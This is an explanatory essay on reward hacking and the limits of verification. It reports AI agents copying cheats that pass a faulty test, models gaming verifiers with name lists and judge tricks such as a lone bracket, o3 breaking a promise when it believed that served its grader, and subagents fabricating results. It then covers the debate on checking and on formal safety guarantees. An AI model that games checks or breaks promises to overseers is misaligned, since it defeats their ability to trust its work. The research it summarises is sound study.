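Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used divergence in 2022 to study what happens when a system optimises an imperfect score too far. They treated one learned model's scores as the true standard, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then optimised against the imitations. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in true score roughly followed these curves:

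- Best of n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the models. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the best result came at 54 samples, the gains would not disappear until about 450,000, so people filtering outputs in that setting would have plenty of warning. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model to achieve a similar gain, so equal divergences do not mean equal amounts of optimisation.

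### Showing the model what passed

The limits for filtering assume that every sample comes from the same model with the same prompt. Once a system puts an accepted candidate into the next prompt, later samples come from a different distribution, and an exploit that was extremely unlikely at first can become very likely.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments on AI agents with fixed weights to measure how large this effect can be. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it, so an honest agent had to submit a program that failed or report the fault. In one set of experiments, the agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with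 4% of agents when the record contained only honest work.

Labeling a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop agents who saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record, nearly always with a "rejected" label, cheated anyway. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Similarly, a program search system that stores an exploit with a low score or a warning may still teach it to the model, so deleting the exploit from the material used in prompts is safer.

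The cheating also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new session removed most of the effect.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and let the others see the work of six neighbours. Nothing was labelled "accepted". Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. In a separate experiment with small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second.

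These rates probably overstate the danger for a typical program search, where honest work can also earn a good score. They also depend on the model. Most of the detailed tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

### Changing the weights

In the simplest case, training on a yes-or-no verdict is no worse than filtering. Suppose a model's answers to a question are 10% correct, 1% wrong but accepted, and 89% rejected. If training raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor until all answers pass, 91% are correct and 9% are wrong, the same split that filtering gives. The accepted wrong answers have become about nine times likelier, which is the most that a filter accepting 11% of outputs can raise the probability of any answer.

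Training on the verdict differs from filtering because it changes the model's weights, which affect all its answers, including those to questions it has not seen yet. Suppose half of a model's answers sound overconfident, and that overconfident answers pass 60% of the time while others pass 40%. Among accepted answers, 60% are then overconfident. With filtering alone, that share stays at 60%. If the model instead learns after each round to sound like its accepted answers, and the pass rates stay the same on new questions, the share rises to 69% after the second round and about 98% after the tenth.

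Overconfidence spread in this example because it was more common among the answers that passed, even though nobody rewarded it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In a small simulation, a trait that did not affect the reward rose when it was positively correlated with reward and fell when the correlation was negative.

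The same thing can happen to wrong answers that pass. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when their share grows, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let c be the average direction in which the weights must move to make correct answers likelier. Let h be the same for wrong answers that pass, which they call hacks, and r for rejected answers. If q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, that share grows when

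(h − c) · (c − r) + q|h − c|² > 0

The product (h − c) · (c − r) is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours hacks even more. For example, correct answers might tend to be short and neatly laid out, and hacks even more so. The term q|h − c|² is never negative and grows as hacks become more common, so an increase in hacks can contribute to a further increase. If the product is negative enough, the share of hacks shrinks instead.

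The reward can therefore rise while the share of correct answers falls. Suppose the share of answers that pass goes from 50% to 60%, while the share of hacks among them goes from 10% to 30%. Correct answers then fall from 45% of all answers to 42%.

Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can detect these hacks from the training record alone. Suppose ten answers pass. The rewards and the resulting weights are the same whether all ten are correct or three are hacks, so a program with only the record cannot distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on that record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. More logging does not help, so people have to supply separate information about which answers are correct, for instance by auditing a sample. In experiments that included a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced hacks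 and increased correct answers.

The proof does not rule out cheap checks based on knowledge of the task, such as the geometric limit on scores in circle packing.

### Which loopholes training finds

A logic puzzle gives an example of a hack that training can encourage. Each puzzle lists several trains, their cars, and which trains go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks that the directions are right. An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no rule.

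*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) detects this by renaming all the trains and cars and testing the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, repeatedly gave such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not, never did. Some answers disguised the list as a rule by saying that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars.

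Across all the models, 458 of these shortcuts came on puzzles in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 on puzzles in the easier half. GPT-5-mini also used more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, rising from none at the lowest setting to 32 at medium and 84 at high.

The models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so comparing them does not prove that it caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of one model, one with the original verifier and the other with the renaming test. With the original verifier, a gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while with the renaming test it stayed near zero. A small improvement to the verifier removed the incentive to take shortcuts, at least for this one kind of puzzle.

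Outside such puzzles, researchers usually can't measure the true reward during training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, designed a task where they could. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. Because the features have only 124,416 possible combinations, a computer can work out exactly which features mattered in each case.

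They then trained a small model for 150 steps with various flawed verifiers and measured the true score throughout. One verifier checks whether the named features are sufficient to settle the decision, which they always are if the model names all ten. Another counts how many of the important features the explanation includes but ignores irrelevant ones. A third checks only whether the model states the right decision.

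| Reward used in training | Final score from that reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Right decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Important features included | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Named features sufficient | 0.940 | 0.667 |

The true score was 0.731 before this training, so all three flawed verifiers in the table left the model slightly worse than it started. With the sufficiency check, the model learned to pad its explanations. One late example named eight features when only three mattered. It included everything important, but only 3/8 of what it named was relevant. The true score combines these two figures as

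2 × (3/8 × 1) / (3/8 + 1) ≈ 0.55

The verifier that checked only the decision passed nearly every answer, so in 137 of the 150 steps there was no difference between answers to learn from. Random errors in the reward mostly weakened what the model learned, and using a language model as the judge did no harm in this task.

The damage varied between repeat runs. The sufficiency check did worse than the exact reward in all ten repeats, but clearly so in only seven. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the kind of failure in advance by testing each verifier on prepared explanations, some padded, and running a short training trial. The sufficiency check preferred the worse of two explanations about 21% of the time, a useful warning that takes very little work to obtain.

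Testing the verifier alone does not show which of its mistakes a model will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language models that judge mathematics answers. Some of these judges accept a lone opening bracket, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. A model can learn such a trick only if it produces it sometimes and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply three numbers to get what they call exposure:

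exposure = answers per training step × how often the model uses the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose each training step has 256 answers. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and passes the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about once. Training should favor the first trick, even though the judge catches it more often.

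The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. It settled on the trick with the highest exposure in all 12, but on the one the judge accepted most often in only six. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one trick and correctly predicted its replacement three times. Developers who patch a loophole can therefore use the same calculation to identify which trick the model is likely to learn next.

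Difficulty mattered here too, and no trick took hold on easy problems. This is because GRPO gives a passing answer a larger boost when fewer answers in its group pass. In a group of eight, the boost is 2.47 if only one answer passes and 0.35 each if seven pass. On a hard problem, a trick is often the only answer that passes, so training reinforces it strongly.

The original model used any of these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers had to plant them by adding examples to the model's earlier training. At the original rate, 256 answers per step would produce at most 0.028 rewards, and the tricks that took hold were rewarded at least 234 times before they did. Reaching that number at a constant rate would take more than 8,000 steps, whereas these runs had 300. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a short run free of exploits is weak evidence about a much longer one.

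Exposure is one version of a more general rule that training amplifies a behaviour according to how common it already is and how much reward it earns. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the two together better predicted how behaviours would change during training. Beam's developers used these predictions to choose filters and reward changes that removed unwanted habits, such as needless formatting.

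### From exploiting a check to seeking reward

A model that learns to pad its explanations has a narrow bad habit. It would be more worrying if training taught models to look for whatever the grader rewards in any situation, because they would also do this with evaluators they had not encountered in training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training a model on overt reward hacking also made it misbehave on unrelated prompts. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that it learns to do what it was told instead of to break the rules.

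Højmark and colleagues looked for a general interest in the grader in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. When a grader rewards what the developer wants, a model's behaviour doesn't show which of them it is trying to please. The researchers therefore trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the roles reversed.

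In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it could not complete without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when honesty appeared to benefit it, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look safer.

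The trend was similar for neutral choices of coding style. The late version more often followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, but its choices between other authorities, such as users and a fictional European regulation, changed much less. This makes it less likely that training simply made the model more responsive to all documents.

It is uncertain whether other models develop the same tendency. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Yet Olmo 3 models also used shortcuts in the train puzzles. A model can apparently learn to exploit a verifier without learning to care about graders in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post about the o3 study,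 makes the same distinction. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about rewards, while one that does reason about them might behave well.

One possible explanation for the difference is how varied the training is. A trick that works in one kind of task earns no reward in others, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. *Physics of RL*, a post with a simple mathematical model, proposed that more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which researchers can use to test arguments like this one.

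### What training offers in return

Filtering can only select from what a model already produces, and on hard problems almost none of those outputs may be correct. If one output in a million passes, one success takes about a million attempts. If training raises the rate to one in a hundred, it takes about a hundred. This is why AlphaProof learns from Lean's verdicts instead of only using them to filter its proofs.

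*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measured the benefit of training in a setting where the best possible strategy is known. On new problems, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap between the original model and that strategy. But when the original model almost never tried a necessary action, training cut that action's probability by a quarter to a half, while the usual action kept earning rewards because it worked most of the time.

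Training on the verdict can only reward answers the model already produces, which limits harm as well as creativity. A training run of a few million answers is unlikely to include an exploit with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each answer, so it is unlikely to reward one. This protection is incomplete, because training can first make a milder version common and then reward small steps from there. The loss for creative work is serious, because a trained model may stop producing rare ideas that a frozen model would still produce at the original rate.

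If the verifier is sound, training never rewards a false proof. So AlphaProof can practise on millions of problems without learning to prove false statements, as long as Lean's kernel has no bugs it might find. It could still learn to prefer proofs that are ugly or hard to follow.

Even an unreliable verifier can be good enough for training if its mistakes are random. Suppose it accepts correct answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f, whatever they look like. A model that is right with probability c earns an average reward of

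f + (s − f)c

As long as s is greater than f, the model can raise this average only by being right more often. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, going from 50% to 60% correct raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.62. Arunkumar and colleagues cite Plesner and others, who argue that training can tolerate error rates above 10%.

Random verifier errors are a bigger problem for filtering than for training. A filter makes one choice and keeps whichever wrong answer passed by chance, whereas training averages over many answers, so the random errors cancel out. Systematic errors are the main danger in training, because a model can learn to repeat whatever caused them. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which the effects of systematic errors ranged from slowing training to ruining it, and the overall error rate did not predict how severe the effect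 would be.

Developers can also build better verifiers before they train models on the verdicts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that use simulated phone apps to do things like schedule meetings. It compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with the actions a correct solution needs. On 450 hand-marked runs, 99% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. The agents in those runs had not trained against this verifier, so the 99% could fall once a model has had thousands of chances to find incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

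A sensible combination is to train on one verifier and filter with another that the training never used. The second verifier could be the renaming test for the train puzzles and a separately written proof checker for Lean. It gives some independent evidence about what the model has learned. Like held-out data, it loses that value if developers keep adjusting the training until the second verifier's results look good.

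Many systems that keep their model frozen still depend on its earlier training. FunSearch could use its language model as a fairly neutral source of code, but a search built on a current reasoning model starts with one that has already been trained to pass automatic checks. The GPT-5 models used shortcuts in the train puzzles without further training. The limits on filtering still apply to such a model, but they are multiples of its starting rate of exploits, which for some tasks is already far above one in a billion.

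## How far checking reaches beyond mathematics and code

Training on verdicts requires a way to produce them, and for many tasks nobody knows how to do this both reliably and automatically. The fifth premise of the argument for trusted checks is that the tasks people want done can be checked this way. Researchers disagree sharply about how many can.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. An ideal task has five properties:

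- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

One problem AlphaEvolve worked on, fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, has all five properties. A new diet has almost none of them, since anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether this benefits the general population. Preparation can make some tasks easier to check, because once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, every later check takes little effort.

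Wei's rule predicts where AI will improve fastest, which may not be where people can safely rely on it. Wei says any layperson can quickly check that a website like Instagram works, although engineers take years to build one. The layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

### Is checking easier than producing?

*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people will be unable to check the most important outputs of an AI smarter than they are. Such an AI considers options that people would never think of, and the effects of its outputs depend on a world that people only partly understand. Any output powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI must also draw on knowledge that people lack, since otherwise they could have produced it themselves. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody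 could inspect such an output beforehand and confirm that its consequences would be good.

Formal proofs show that people can sometimes check what they cannot follow. Several programs have checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody has read it. This works because everything that bears on a proof's validity is inside the formal system. Yudkowsky's argument is about plans that act on the world, and no formal system contains all the consequences of such plans.

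Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design and still not understand why cold air comes out. They could still build one, switch it on and confirm within minutes that the air was cold, but this trial would not reveal every effect of the machine. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, and chemists did not work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

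Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that, in his experience of research and development, verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain. If so, people could hand AI systems much of the work of making AI safe and judge the results.

But Christiano also thinks there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as possible. These views are compatible because a reviewer can be good enough to pick out useful work and still fail once training has searched long enough for its blind spots. He is most hopeful about training in which the reward function gets smarter along with the AI.

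John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks the trouble starts well before that point. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) cites as evidence the products in Wentworth's house, such as the refrigerator, the desk and the carpet. Wentworth expects that close study of almost any of them would reveal faults worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults. Wentworth expects safety research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

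One commenter on the post objected that Christiano's claim compares the difficulty of checking something with the difficulty of making it. A refrigerator's hidden faults count against the claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them, and for almost everyone it would be far harder.

### Where the two sides disagree

Checking can be much easier than producing and still not be good enough. Suppose a design takes 200 hours to produce and two hours to review. Out of 1,000 designs, 100 have a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 95 of those. Review has then cut the share of flawed designs from 10% to about 0.6%, in 1% of the time it took to produce them. That is excellent for phone apps, but the five flawed designs that pass review are far too many if any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

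Wentworth's argument depends on cases like the second. In the discussion of the post, Wentworth accepts that many properties are easy to verify, but says that a single property blocks delegation if it is necessary for survival and hard to verify. One suggested example is whether a system is strategically deceiving people. Christiano expects people to learn from many smaller failures first, while Yudkowsky focuses on outputs that allow no second chance. Their disagreement is therefore partly about how AI development will go, and examples of easy or difficult checks cannot settle it.

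They also make different assumptions about who is producing the work. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop, but programs that stop are easy to write, so a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. The same policy works for many kinds of confusing work, but it doesn't protect against work that looks clear and contains a hidden flaw. Accidents produce a few such flaws, whereas a generator that is trying to deceive its reviewers, or was rewarded in training for getting past them, could produce many.

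A second reviewer can help, because confirming a particular fault is usually easier than finding it. For example, anyone could run the short proof of `False` that exposed the Collatz bug. But there is no equally simple way to demonstrate that a program has no faults, so this method works only if some reviewer finds the fault.

### Research that no program can score

Research is a useful test case because experts review it routinely, yet no program can reliably score it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

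AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to graphics processors. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The agents handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing a fault that kept crashing their rented machines. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the project on unfamiliar data, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

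The agent's own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, had raised the same objection, pointing out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not rule out others. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in either project. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The AI reviewer recognised problems that the agents could not fix, which seems to support Christiano. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The results give some idea of how often the reviewer accepts bad papers, but not how often it accepts good ones. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

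Human reviewers are not very consistent either. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, each rejects about half of the papers the other accepts. Conference review therefore falls well short of Wei's first property, that everyone agrees on what a good solution is.

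The original authors were probably better judges, because they had spent months on the same questions. But they knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Reviews this thorough take experts days, so the study could cover only two papers. A training run that needs millions of verdicts could not use this kind of check.

A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, so the failures were not specific to one model. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better, but their papers will take just as long to judge, and perhaps longer if the mistakes become subtler.

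More encouragingly, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the experiments did not support them. In five cases a subagent, a helper working for the main agent, made up or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught it each time.

Checking whether a research question was worth asking is even harder. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had compared these reviewers' verdicts with human decisions, so the marks are hard to trust.

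### Extending proof to actions

Some researchers hope to bring more of the world within reach of an exact check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
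- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997, is an early version of the idea. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program follows a safety policy, such as never accessing memory that belongs to other programs. The customer's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the customer does not have to trust the supplier. Necula's policies concerned the inside of a computer, which engineers can describe exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees about effects outside the computer.

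Their main argument is that testing cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even that is optimistic, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would pass such a test 37% of the time. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to behave differently around self-driving cars.

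AI has been compared with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

### A refrigerator with a proof

Suppose a learned controller runs a vaccine refrigerator, and tries to save electricity by choosing when to cool. The safety specification is that the temperature must always stay between 2°C and 8°C. The world model has three assumptions:

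- The temperature starts between 2°C and 8°C.
- With the cooler on, it falls steadily by 0.1 to 0.3 degrees a minute.
- With the cooler off, it rises steadily by at most 0.2 degrees a minute, or stays the same.

Engineers add a simple rule that overrides the controller. Every minute, the rule turns the cooler on if the temperature is 7°C or higher and off if it is 3°C or lower. Between those temperatures, the rule does not override the controller.

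The proof considers what can happen in one minute:

| Temperature now | Cooler | Temperature a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8°C | On | 6.7 to 7.9°C |
| Between 3 and 7°C | Controller decides | 2.7 to 7.2°C |
| 2 to 3°C | Off | 2 to 3.2°C |

Every result is between 2°C and 8°C, so the refrigerator starts each new minute within the limits, and the same argument applies again for as long as it runs. The proof does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers could replace the controller with a much cleverer one without changing the proof.

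The proof also holds if the thermometer is wrong by up to half a degree. At the warm end, the cooler might stay off until the true temperature is just under 7.5°C, and a minute later the temperature is still below 7.7°C. At the cold end, the cooler might run at just above 2.5°C, which leaves the temperature above 2.2°C.

Suppose someone leaves the door open on a hot day, and the temperature rises by half a degree a minute even with the cooler on. Starting from 7.5°C, it passes 8°C in just over a minute. The proof is still valid, because it shows only that the temperature stays within the limits if the world model is right. Nobody has proved the cooling rates, which come from measurements, or that 2 to 8°C keeps the vaccines usable, which is a medical judgement built into the specification.

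Dalrymple and colleagues recommend making the world model cautious, so that it covers unlikely events as well as likely ones. But if the model includes an open door, the proof fails, because no controller can keep this refrigerator cold enough with the door open. That result is useful because the engineers could respond with a stronger cooler or a door that closes itself.

They could also settle for a probability. If the door stays open too long on at most one day in 1,000, and the other assumptions hold, the risk is at most 0.1% a day, or 36.5% over a year. The arithmetic is exact, but the one-in-1,000 figure is an estimate of how people behave.

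### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Its main example of what proof can do is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by software bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

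Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A simulation also needs accurate starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

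A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the proposal requires less than this. One of its examples is a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order, with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could prove this without simulating a human body, by giving the machine a list of forbidden sequences and showing that its software rejects every order containing one. This would be a real improvement on having no guarantee, but the proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

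Another of Dickson's objections applies even to this modest version. The proof describes a design, so the owner has to know that the physical machine matches it, with no faulty parts or secret changes. Users of an online chatbot cannot even tell whether the company is running the program that the proof describes. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspection, which AI companies may refuse to allow.

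In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of the proponents, agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. Engineers have made little use of formal methods so far, but he expects much more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics, so the past may be a poor guide.

The second prediction has come true, as AI-written proofs now run to millions of lines. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving, but doubted it would help as much with modelling the world. Mathematicians give a proof system its axioms, but to model a refrigerator, someone has to measure how fast it warms up.

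Tegmark suggests avoiding part of the modelling problem by starting with what a neural network has learned. In one small example, researchers took a network that had learned to add, extracted its method as a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Addition has an exact specification, so the example does not show how to do the same for a skill such as diagnosing an illness.

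In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software of this kind can match neural networks at what they do best. Hatfield-Dodds also warns that a system built only to give answers can easily become one that acts. Someone only has to ask it for the best next command for a robot, carry out that command, and repeat.

The refrigerator's rule would still work after this change, because it overrides the controller's commands wherever they come from. But the rule controls only the cooler. If the same AI could also order vaccines or message staff, the proof would not limit what it ordered or told them.
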